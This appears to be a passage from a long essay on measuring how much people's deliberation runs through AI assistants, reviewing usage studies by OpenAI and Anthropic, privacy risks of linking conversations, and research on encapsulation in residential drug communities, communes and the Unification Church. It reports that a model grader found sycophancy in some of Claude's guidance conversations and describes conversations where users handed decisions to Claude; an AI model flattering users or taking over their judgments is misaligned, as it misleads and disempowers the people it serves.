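The researchers also invited both groups to answer 11 questions and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users. The differences between the groups were small. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The respondents may have differed from the people whose conversations the classifiers examined, because answering was optional and the invitation appeared only on the website, although the voice mode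 had started out on phones.

Phang and colleagues could compare about 400 people's answers with their conversations. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and the narrower ones for affection, support-seeking and treating the model as human. The classifiers evidently detect something that users recognize in themselves. But people can consider ChatGPT a friend without needing it, so this is better evidence that the classifiers measure bonding than that they measure dependence.

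Cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Most users triggered most of the classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations, or never.

The classifiers look for emotion, so they would probably miss someone who calmly asks for help with every decision and can no longer make one alone. There are also no conversations to classify during an outage, so the classifier for distress at unavailability can work only if the person mentions the distress afterwards.

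### An executive and a lonely man

An executive might run every decision past an assistant, from hiring a finance director to moving a meeting, and find it a useful check. If the service closed, she would go back to asking her deputy and not miss the assistant. Her consultation rate is 100%, whether or not her choices are weighted by their stakes.

On the instrumental subscale of the LLM-D12, she would strongly agree that the assistant is her go-to and that she consults it on decisions she could make alone. If she strongly disagreed with the other four statements, she would score 16, while Ana, who consults an assistant on 30% of her choices, scores 20.

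Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a chatbot about old films for two hours every evening. That is 12.5% of a 16-hour waking day, five times Ana's share. He never asks it what to do, so his consultation rate is zero. But when the service goes down for a night, he paces the flat and can't sleep, so he would score high on any scale that covers distress at separation.

A dependence scale can't replace a measure of mediated share, or vice versa, if people can score high on one and low on the other. We then can't infer from a high mediated share that someone needs the assistant, or from severe dependence that the assistant mediates any of their deliberation.

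The executive may be wrong about herself. After a year of checking everything, she may have lost confidence without noticing, as some of Milton and colleagues' participants feared they had. We would find that out by watching her decide without the assistant, since her rate would be 100% whether or not she had lost confidence.

The man's case is also slightly oversimplified. If he talks to the assistant for two hours a night, he will probably discuss a decision at some point, such as whether to ring his sister. His share might then be 2% instead of zero, still far below the executive's.

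These cases show that dependence can be high while mediated share is low, or the reverse, but they don't show that this is usual. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who used chatbots more often also rated themselves as more dependent (a correlation of 0.53). That association is substantial, but many people could still resemble the executives and lonely men described above. None of these studies measured what fraction of people's choices went through an assistant, so the correlation between dependence and mediated share is unknown.

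### Whether dependence predicts a rising share

Dependence and the mediated share can differ today, but dependence may raise the share later. Someone who feels uneasy deciding alone has a reason to ask the assistant about the next choice too. With less practice at deciding, they may lose more confidence and ask more often. The lonely man may start asking the chatbot for advice because he has come to trust it as company. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that an emotional bond could increase practical reliance in this way. If dependence does raise the share, a dependence score could give early warning of the rise.

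The evidence that dependence leads to growing use is suggestive at best. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who considered themselves dependent typically said their use had "increased a lot", while the others said it had "increased a little". But participants reported both at the same time, so growing use may have led them to call themselves dependent. The trial found the opposite order, with people who used ChatGPT for longer ending up more dependent.

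Phang and colleagues followed power users over time. For most, the proportion of conversations with affective cues stayed flat or fell, and it rose for only a small number. This counts somewhat against the idea that emotional use normally escalates. However, people entered the power-user group on an unusually busy day, which may also have been an unusually emotional one, so we would expect some decline anyway. The cues also don't measure how much people deliberate with the assistant.

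A direct test would measure both dependence and mediated share, then measure the share again six months later. Researchers could fit a simple model:

later share = a + b × current share + c × dependence score

If c is above zero, people who are more dependent now tend to have a higher share later than others who started with the same share. Suppose c is half a percentage point per point on the dependence scale, and two people each consult an assistant on 30% of their choices. If one scores 10 for dependence and the other scores 30, the model predicts that the second person's share will be 10 percentage points higher than the first's six months later. The dependence score would have to come from items about being without the assistant, because the "go-to" statement would just be a second measure of the current share.

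Researchers should also run the test in reverse, to see whether a high share predicts later dependence. Neither result would prove causation, since a divorce, for example, could give someone both more decisions to make and more need of comfort.

The executive's rate can't rise above 100%, so it's more useful to ask whether it would fall if her company stopped paying for the assistant. She might go back to asking a deputy if she didn't need it, or pay for it herself if she did.

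## What developers' usage analyses count

The company that runs Ana's assistant can see four conversations from her day. Three are about choices and one is the translation, so her conversation share for choices is 75%. But she consults the assistant on only 30% of her choices. The company cannot calculate the 30% because it has no record of the seven choices she settled without the assistant.

A conversation share is the fraction of an assistant's conversations that are of a given kind. Companies normally publish it for all of a service's users combined. These figures cover far more people than any survey or diary study, and they come from what people typed, so they don't rely on memory.

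### How software turns conversations into percentages

Employees could read a sample of conversations and count the ones about choices. But people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and affairs, and few would want a stranger to read them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a tool in which language models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced it. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and gives more detail in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). An analysis has five steps:

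1. The company draws a random sample of conversations from a set period.
2. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
3. If the answers are numbers or come from a list of options, the software adds them up. If they are sentences, it groups those with similar meanings into clusters, and a model writes a title and a short description for each cluster.
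4. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
5. Researchers receive the descriptions and the totals, but never the conversations.

If the sample included Ana's conversation about the job, the model might summarize it as "deciding whether to accept a job offer". The software would group that summary with similar ones. A researcher might then learn that 0.3% of conversations were about weighing job offers, but would not learn that Ana moved from 40 to 60 or that she also asked her brother.

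Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which wander more. The test also covered only topics, and recognizing that a conversation is about a job is much easier than judging whether someone has handed the decision to the assistant.

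### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI has used a simpler pipeline, without clusters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers one randomly chosen message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to categories the researchers had written in advance. The model also read up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" makes no sense alone. When the researchers compared occupations or levels of education, they could see results only for groups of at least 100 users.

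The sample leaves out people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. It also leaves out deleted conversations. People may be quicker to delete a conversation about an affair than one about a spreadsheet, so the sample could underrepresent deliberation about private matters.

Chatterji and colleagues sorted the messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting a piece of work such as an email or some code, and "expressing" covers messages that do neither. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing were about level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking made up 51.6% of messages, doing 34.6% and expressing 13.8%.

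The share of ChatGPT use that supports deliberation could be above or below the 49% classified as asking. The researchers' examples of asking include both what to look for in a health plan and who was president after Lincoln, and only the health plan question involves a choice. Some deliberation also falls under doing. For example, a person who has ChatGPT write a reply to a partner's angry text may be letting it determine what to say.

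Narrower categories don't solve the problem. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, but this category leaves out choices about money, health and work. How-to advice accounts for 8.5%, but it includes requests that need little deliberation, such as how to turn off a screensaver. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages using an American government list of work activities, and 8.5% fell under making decisions and solving problems. However, two people who applied the list to the same 100 messages often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

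The model did much better at distinguishing asking from doing and expressing. Its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 0.74, higher than the annotators' average agreement with one another (0.60). The 49% figure for asking is therefore fairly reliable, but it doesn't measure deliberation.

For part of the study, the researchers sampled up to six messages per user, which weighted people more equally. This comes closer to measuring individuals, but six messages are too few. If exactly half of someone's messages are asking messages, about 22% of six-message samples will contain either at most one or at least five.

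### Requests for personal guidance

The definition in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is much closer to deliberation. Anthropic counted conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to someone they have a crush on. It excluded requests for objective information or general opinions. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. A language model classified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance.

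Health and wellness made up 27% of those requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest concerned personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

This definition misses some deliberation too. If Ana asks how long the commute to the new job would take, she is gathering facts for a choice, but the classifier should treat her question as a request for information. The definition also excludes someone deliberating about which supplier their employer should use, because that choice isn't about their personal life. The 6% therefore probably understates the share of conversations that involve any step of deliberation.

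In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. We can't conclude that the other 78% consulted only Claude. Ana might have already asked her brother but not mentioned him, because the assistant doesn't need to know about him to compare two salaries. She might also ask him the next day. The 22% includes people whose other source was a website, so it doesn't count only those who had talked to another person.

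Some users told Claude that they had come to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Claude may have given them advice they would otherwise have gone without. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead. Only an experiment of the kind described earlier could show that.

Anthropic also had a model grade the conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The model found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. A conversation counts towards the 6% whether Claude simply agrees that someone's partner is to blame or questions the person's account.

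### Why a conversation share is not a mediated share

Ana's conversation share can change a lot while her deliberation stays the same. The table assumes that the company assigns each conversation to one topic, as Anthropic's tool does when it forms clusters.

| How Ana uses the assistant | Conversation share | Consultation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three conversations about choices, one translation | 75% | 30% |
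| The same, plus four more translations | 38% | 30% |
| Everything in one conversation, filed under the job | 100% | 30% |
| Everything in one conversation, filed under translation | 0% | 30% |

Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, so the last two rows describe a minority of cases. The problem in the second row is more common. Any increase in other uses lowers the share of conversations about choices, even if people bring as many choices as before.

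Readers might also think that people have started asking for more advice when only another use has declined. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to specialized coding tools. If those messages left ChatGPT and nothing else changed, the share of every other kind of message, including requests for advice, would rise by about 8% of its previous value.

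A figure for a whole service also doesn't show how use differs between people. Imagine two towns of 100 people, where everyone faces 100 choices a month and has 100 conversations with an assistant. In the first town, each person asks about six of their choices, one per conversation, and uses the other 94 conversations for translation and homework. In the second town, six people ask about every choice they face, also one per conversation, and the other 94 people never ask about any. In both towns, 6% of conversations are about a choice.

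In both towns, a researcher who takes one conversation at random from each person will find that about 6% of the conversations concern a choice. But in the first town the assistant has a small part in everyone's deliberation, while in the second it has a part in every choice that six people make and in none of their neighbours' choices. If we are worried about people who do all their thinking with an assistant, those six are the only ones in either town.

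The average consultation rate is also 6% in both towns, but only because I gave people as many conversations as choices. If everyone in the first town faced 600 choices a month and still asked the assistant about six of them, their consultation rate would be 1%, while the conversation share would stay at 6%.

Two conversations from each person would be enough to tell the towns apart. Both would concern a choice for about 0.3% of people in the first town and 6% in the second. Anthropic's original million conversations included about 361,000 from people already in the sample, which it set aside to keep one conversation per user. It could use those to find out which town its users resemble more.

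### Handing over judgments and decisions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to count conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't reflect their values. They call this disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it had happened.

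Researchers analyzed 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three of the scales concern mediation and dependence: whether the user hands over value judgments, hands over actions, or relies on the assistant in order to function. The researchers then used clustering to describe the common patterns.

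The rates below are fractions of all the conversations, as given in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Scale | Level | What the user does | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments | Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority | 1 in 70 |
| | Moderate | Regularly has the AI judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| | Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |
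| Actions | Mild | Seeks input or direction on minor decisions | 1 in 47 |
| | Moderate | Regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | 1 in 113 |
| | Severe | Hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reliance | Mild | Checks habitually or feels some discomfort without the AI | 1 in 150 |
| | Moderate | Has difficulty functioning without it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
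| | Severe | Cannot function without it | 1 in 2,500 |

These categories are much narrower than mediation. If someone talks through a job offer with Claude, and Claude asks useful questions and leaves the decision to them, the correct rating for actions is "none", even though Claude mediated their weighing of the offer. The executive who checks every decision with an assistant might never be rated above "mild".

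The patterns behind the higher ratings are more extreme. In one cluster, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. In another, people repeatedly asked whether their partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted Claude's answer. A cluster for severe reliance included the question "should I shower or eat first". Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter came from people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the rest had some support, but with gaps.

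The rates vary greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues report moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, including the potential to distort beliefs, in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. About 40% of conversations involved software, so the overall rates would be higher on a service with the same personal conversations and fewer programmers.

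To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy because each scale has only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would do so whenever the correct answer was "none", "mild" or "moderate".

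Fifty conversations are also too few to check whether the rarest ratings are correct. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 6,000 as severe for actions, those mistakes could account for the whole reported rate. The analysis also missed cases. In a separate test, the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations that the full analysis would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right.

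People appear to like conversations with potential for disempowerment. Among more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike. The proportion was below average when people appeared to have acted on advice against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. This drop is partly a result of the method, because the model that classified the conversations often identified such cases from expressions of regret.

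People who rate conversations may not be typical, and they might have liked a different answer even more. But the result suggests that satisfaction can't show whether someone is handing over too much of their deliberation. A person who wants to stop agonizing over a decision will be grateful to an assistant that makes it for them.

### Outside researchers and the wording of questions

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions in all of these studies, and outsiders could not ask their own. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received totals from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, potential for misuse and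 accuracy, but the groups were free to publish unflattering results.

The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves. People delegated them most often when they wanted professional guidance on subjects like law or finance. In nearly three quarters of conversations, though, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced.

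Over half of people's conversations with Claude can be about consequential tasks even if they bring it few of the consequential tasks they handle. Suppose a solicitor handles 200 consequential tasks in a month and has 20 conversations with Claude, 11 of them about consequential tasks. The conversation share is 55%, but Claude has a part in only 5.5% of the tasks. A consequential task may also involve little deliberation, such as drafting a separation agreement when the couple have already agreed on the terms.

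The pilot also showed that the results depend heavily on how a question is worded. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks as they see the results. The outside groups couldn't do that, because each new set of results would have needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording was flawed.

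A common mistake is to ask a question that forces the model to answer even when the conversation doesn't contain an answer. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a model asked about every user's attitude to running may conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. If a study of deliberation asked "What decision is this person making?", the model could easily find one in Ana's translation, such as how formal the letter should be, and the conversation share would approach 100%. It would be better to ask first whether the person is deciding what to do, with "no" and "unclear" as possible answers.

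Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same conversations can also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what those categories contain.

METR researchers are having Claude estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, and those estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study. A model could eventually estimate how long someone would have deliberated alone in a similar way, but those estimates would be hard to check because there are no records of how long people take to make decisions such as whether to divorce.

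### Linking one person's conversations

The three large studies looked at conversations one at a time, or at single messages with a little context. This makes it hard to identify the people whose deliberation an assistant mediates most. To get a severe rating for actions, someone has to hand over many decisions, in several parts of life, within one conversation. A man who asks about his marriage, his mortgage and his children's school in separate conversations might get three moderate ratings, even though he might get a severe one if he asked the same questions in one long conversation.

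We also can't tell how many people the flagged conversations come from. About one conversation in 113 had a moderate rating for actions. Suppose everyone has 30 conversations a month. If the moderate ratings are spread at random, about 23% of users will have at least one in a month. If they all come from people who get that rating in every conversation, fewer than 1% of users will. In the first case, many people would occasionally let Claude make a significant decision. In the second, a few people would do so constantly.

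Conversations alone also don't show what people do next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in 0.018% of conversations, but they could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation. They would miss someone who sent a message that Claude wrote, regretted it, and either never mentioned it again or mentioned it a week later in a new conversation, which nobody would connect with the original advice.

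If a company linked each person's conversations over a year, it could count how many choices the person brought to the assistant, treating five conversations about one job offer as a single choice. It could also see whether the person first asked about recipes and later about their marriage, and whether they stopped mentioning friends. Such linking is technically possible, since OpenAI's study of emotional use of ChatGPT already produced figures for each user.

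The main drawback of linking a person's conversations is the loss of privacy. Thousands of people might ask about leaving nursing, about a divorce or about a child with a rare illness, but perhaps only one person asks about all three in the same year, and a neighbour could recognize her. Anthropic's current protections depend partly on avoiding such links. Each study uses a new random sample from a different period, so an outsider can't combine the results to follow one person. The company says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time. It also keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so a year-long study would require it to keep the conversations, or a running record of them, for longer.

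Experts disagree about how well even the unlinked data protects people. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from a test on 5,000 conversations. After the 2026 pilot, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results. They failed, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

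But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker who already knows a little about someone can sometimes defeat all of the tool's layers of protection. In tests on the researchers' own copy of the tool, using made-up medical conversations, the attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical on its real traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outsiders more access makes the attack more tempting, and that only a mathematical guarantee of privacy would be enough. I think their experiment is a good reason not to publish written summaries of linked conversations, since a summary of someone's year would be much more useful to an attacker than a summary of one chat.

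A company could learn much of what we want to know without such summaries. Its software could count the choices each account brought in a month, and the company could publish only the number of accounts in each range, such as none, 1 to 10 or 11 to 50, leaving out any range with few accounts. The tool already tracks accounts, because it must check that each cluster comes from enough of them. Tamkin and colleagues explain that mathematical privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. Such guarantees are easier to apply to a short table of counts, for instance by adding a small random error to each number.

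This table would distinguish the town where everyone asks now and then from the town where six people ask about everything, but it wouldn't give anyone's mediated share. If all Ana's days were like the one described here, she would bring 90 of her 300 choices to the assistant in a 30-day month. Someone who faced only 90 choices and brought every one would appear in the same row. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask both of them about the choices they made without the assistant.

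## What encapsulation means in high-demand groups

Questions about the choices Ana makes without the assistant would also cover the people she talks to, such as her brother. Encapsulation removes such people from a group member's life. We need to know what it consists of before asking whether heavy use of an assistant could resemble it.

Encapsulation concerns what Rudy and Greil call "reference others", the people whose opinions a newcomer takes seriously, such as parents and old friends. A stranger's disapproval of the group hardly matters, and a brother who has already joined poses no threat to it.

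The definition rests on Rudy and Greil's view that people come to see themselves and the world as those around them do. A newcomer whose closest companions all share the group's outlook will gradually find it obvious, while one who has dinner with a sceptical sister every Sunday may not. Rudy and Greil compare such groups to cocoons, which protect what is changing inside from the outside.

Encapsulation can be physical, social, or ideological. Physical encapsulation uses barriers or boundaries to keep members and outsiders apart. Social encapsulation regulates when and how newcomers may meet outsiders, and has them spend most of their time with established members. Ideological encapsulation shapes how members regard the outsiders they do meet, so that outsiders' objections carry less weight.

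### Residential drug communities

Chuck Dederich, a former member of Alcoholics Anonymous, started Synanon in 1958 as a residential community for people addicted to narcotics. It became the model for others, including Daytop Village and Odyssey House. Rudy and Greil relied on personal accounts and on books by researchers who had observed these communities, and did no fieldwork there themselves. Some of the people who wrote the personal accounts may have had an interest in making the communities look good.

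The communities did not lock newcomers in, although some newcomers would have gone to prison if they had left. At Synanon they could go for a walk or run an errand if a senior resident went with them. Daytop allowed newcomers no visits from friends or family, and no letters or phone calls in either direction. At Odyssey House newcomers spent their first 72 hours with an assigned "buddy".

Daytop also forbade residents to spend time alone, and it required older residents to befriend newcomers and stop them from withdrawing. But it strongly discouraged newcomers from talking to one another, in case they reinforced each other's doubts.

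The community also recruited newcomers' families, telling them to hang up if their son telephoned and to return unopened any letter he smuggled out. If he came home with stories of abuse, they were to slam the door in his face after telling him to go back. A newcomer who left could therefore find that the people most likely to take his side had already agreed not to listen to him.

Ideological encapsulation is harder to see in a list of rules. Daytop expected residents to believe that a moral divide now separated them from everyone still living as they once had. Synanon assumed that newcomers couldn't yet cope with "squares", its word for conventional people outside.

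Encapsulation is not harmful by definition, and there is a reasonable case for some of it. A heroin user's old friends may be the people who sell him heroin, and he might well be better off without their opinions. Rudy and Greil argue that the communities had to demand so much because they were trying to change an entire way of life. But the rules that kept dealers away also kept members' mothers away. Most of those who completed the programmes stayed on as professional ex-addicts, and Rudy and Greil describe them as converted rather than rehabilitated.

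We can't tell how much of the change came from encapsulation. Residents also moved up through a series of jobs and privileges, and they faced group sessions in which others attacked their past and present behaviour. Daytop gave about fifty "haircuts" a week, in which several people took turns shouting abuse at a resident who had broken a rule. Many newcomers dropped out early, so those who stayed may have been the ones most willing to change.

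### Four related ideas

The sociologists Lofland and Stark had already separated the loss of outside ties from time spent with a group in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965). They studied a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members believed that a Korean teacher would soon restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden. They disguised the group's name, but it was an early branch of the Unification Church, whose members the public later called "Moonies".

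Lofland and Stark's model has seven conditions for conversion. A person must feel lasting tension, tend to look for religious solutions, think of themselves as a religious seeker, and meet the group at a turning point in life. They must then form a bond with a member, have no outside attachments strong enough to hold them back, and interact intensively with the group. All 15 converts for whom Lofland and Stark had full information fitted the model, but this is limited evidence because they developed the model from the same small group of people.

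Intensive interaction means daily and even hourly access to committed members. Without this access, people might accept the doctrine but not act on it. Several early converts remained inactive for months, until the group's missionary moved into a house a few dozen yards from the others. The group took some 11 months to persuade a German immigrant's sister to leave her private apartment. Two months after moving in with the group, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

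Outside attachments, by contrast, could draw a person away from the group. One student had begun to accept the doctrine, but his new wife was embarrassed by the group. He came to a prayer meeting in tears and announced that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. He did not stop believing it until months later. He left because he cared more about his wife than about the members, not because she had refuted the doctrine.

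Most converts had nobody like her. They had moved recently, were estranged from their families, or knew people too distant to notice what was happening, so the group had few close ties to cut. They may have ended up about as isolated as newcomers to Daytop, but they were mostly isolated before they joined, whereas Daytop imposed the isolation.

Erving Goffman's idea of the total institution adds control over daily life. He developed it from his study of a psychiatric hospital in Washington, DC (Sundberg, 2024, *The Promise of Total Institutions in the Sociology of Organizations*). In a total institution, people live and work together under detailed rules, cut off from wider society, and need permission for things adults normally decide for themselves. Prisons, barracks, boarding schools and monasteries are also examples.

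Goffman also found that enclosure often fails to change people. Patients didn't necessarily accept that they were mentally ill, and they developed an "underlife" of shared ways of getting around the rules. Sundberg, who has studied monasteries and the French Foreign Legion, expects less of this among people who have chosen to submit. A prisoner can be cut off from the outside world and spend all day with people who despise the prison. Encapsulation in Rudy and Greil's sense requires the insiders to agree with the group, so Daytop's rule about newcomers talking to one another matters as much as its rule about letters.

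Lewis Coser's term "greedy" describes organisations that demand a person's total allegiance rather than a share of their energy. Rudy and Greil consider the drug communities an extreme case. The term adds competition between loyalties to the idea of encapsulation, and it doesn't require physical isolation. Someone could live at home, give every evening and most of their salary to a political party, and still argue about the party with their husband. The party would be greedy, but it wouldn't fully encapsulate them, because they would still be discussing it with someone outside it.

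The psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who studied "thought reform" in Communist China, emphasised control of communication. This covers what people read and hear, whom they meet and, in Lifton's account, what they can admit to themselves. A group that let a member visit her parents but forbade her to mention her doubts would control communication without preventing contact.

### Communes that lasted and communes that didn't

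Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968) is the best-known attempt to test such ideas against outcomes. It compares nineteenth-century American utopian communities that endured with others that soon collapsed, and identifies six processes that build commitment: sacrifice, investment, renunciation, communion, mortification and surrender. Renunciation, which involves giving up competing relationships, is the closest to encapsulation, while communion, which binds members to the group as a whole, is closer to intensive interaction. Kanter found that enduring communities generally made more use of strategies based on these processes. Those strategies included strict regulation of outside contacts, according to the Kirkus review of her later book, *Commitment and Community*.

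This is some evidence that insulation helps a community survive, but insulation came with other rules. A commune that restricted visitors might also have required members to hand over their property, worship together and give up alcohol. We can't tell from Kanter's overall finding how long it would have lasted if it had kept those other rules but let members see whom they liked.

*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews several decades of objections to Kanter's study. Kanter counted a community as successful if it lasted 25 years, which one critic called arbitrary. Another pointed out that the number of strategies a community used does not show how strong each one was. Her coding also ignored change over time, so a community that was celibate for only part of its history counted as celibate. The sociologist John Hall re-examined her data and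 found that a shared ethnic background was strongly associated with commitment.

Hall's finding suggests another explanation for the link between insulation and longevity. Settlers who arrived together from one part of Europe might have had little contact with their neighbours because they spoke a different language, and might have stayed together because they shared that language and a faith. The community would then be both insulated and long-lived, even if insulation had done nothing to help it last.

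Rules against outside contact can also help a community survive without changing anyone's mind. Rubin and colleagues describe a study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler, who found that the most effective demands were those that were hard to fake, such as wearing a uniform or limiting communication with outsiders. Half-committed people are unlikely to accept such demands, so a strict commune could last because its rules had kept doubters from joining.

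Lasting may also be the wrong test of a commune's success. A commune that disbands after five happy years may have done what its members wanted, while one that survives for fifty may have made it too hard to leave. Rubin and colleagues surveyed present-day communities, with 215 usable responses, and measured success by satisfaction with how the community made decisions. The structure of decision-making mattered more than any other factor they tested. But usually only one person answered for each community, and that person may have been more satisfied than the rest. Neither a commune's lifespan nor satisfaction with its decision-making measures how many dissenting voices a member no longer hears.

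### Who joined the Unification Church

Studies of recruitment follow individuals, so they come closer to showing how encapsulation affects a person. By the 1970s, the Unification Church was inviting people to residential workshops, and newspapers were accusing it of brainwashing them. The Spectator (1984) reported that guests at these workshops were never left alone.

The sociologist Eileen Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% did not join and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a Spectator review of her book on the study, 4% of the people tracked were still full-time members after two years.

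The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) describes his study of 104 people in a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first workshop, which lasted two days, 71% dropped out. Those who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who left. Only 9% of the original group eventually joined.

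Galanter compared the joiners with the people who dropped out later. The two groups held the church's beliefs equally strongly and felt equally close to its members, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside. We would expect this if outsiders can hold a person back, as the student's wife did, even after the person has come to like the group and agree with it.

The evidence is limited because the percentages imply about nine joiners and 21 late dropouts. Weak outside ties may also be correlated with something else that makes people join, such as having no job to return to. And the finding concerns how strong people's outside ties were, so it doesn't show that the church had cut them.

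Joining a group is also an imperfect sign of conversion. Snow and Machalek (1983) object to treating membership as proof that someone has adopted the group's outlook. A person may move into a group's house for the company and the low rent without sharing its beliefs, and another may hold all of those beliefs without moving in.

### The dispute over how conversion works

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking or being given cyanide. Many people concluded that only mind control could explain it. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes how the deaths won sympathy for the theory that new religions brainwashed their recruits, and for "deprogramming". In deprogramming, people hired by a member's family kidnapped the member and held them until they renounced the faith.

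Those who thought the controlled environment mattered most were mainly psychologists and psychiatrists, and they generally drew on Lifton. They could point to real similarities between the groups' techniques and those used on American soldiers captured in the Korean War. Christianity Today's *The Four Steps to Cultic Conversion* makes this comparison, and lists the removal of all social and emotional support among the techniques used on the soldiers. However, the soldiers were captives, while recruits could go home after a weekend with the group. The article adds that whether a given group brainwashes people has to be judged case by case.

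Most sociologists rejected the brainwashing theory. Barker argued that the technique could not be irresistible, since 90% of people resisted it, or irreversible, since most recruits overcame it within two years. She also criticised the theory's supporters for relying on former members who had been deprogrammed. Several studies found that these people condemned their old groups much more harshly than those who had left on their own.

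Accounts from current members have the opposite weakness. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, point out that converts reinterpret their past in light of their new beliefs, so they may describe a desperate search that they didn't notice at the time. The Unification Church also courted academics with conferences, and sociologists argued about whether to attend. Barker attended, but she got independent funding for her research and insisted on a full membership list so that she could select interviewees at random.

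Barker's figures refute the claim that the workshops overpowered everyone who attended, but the closed environment may still have had an effect. Suppose 2% of guests would have joined after a series of evening talks, going home each night, and 10% joined after a residential workshop. The residential setting would then be responsible for four in five of the recruits, even though 90% of guests didn't join. Neither Barker's figures nor Galanter's include a group that heard the same message without the isolation, so we don't know what share would have joined without it.

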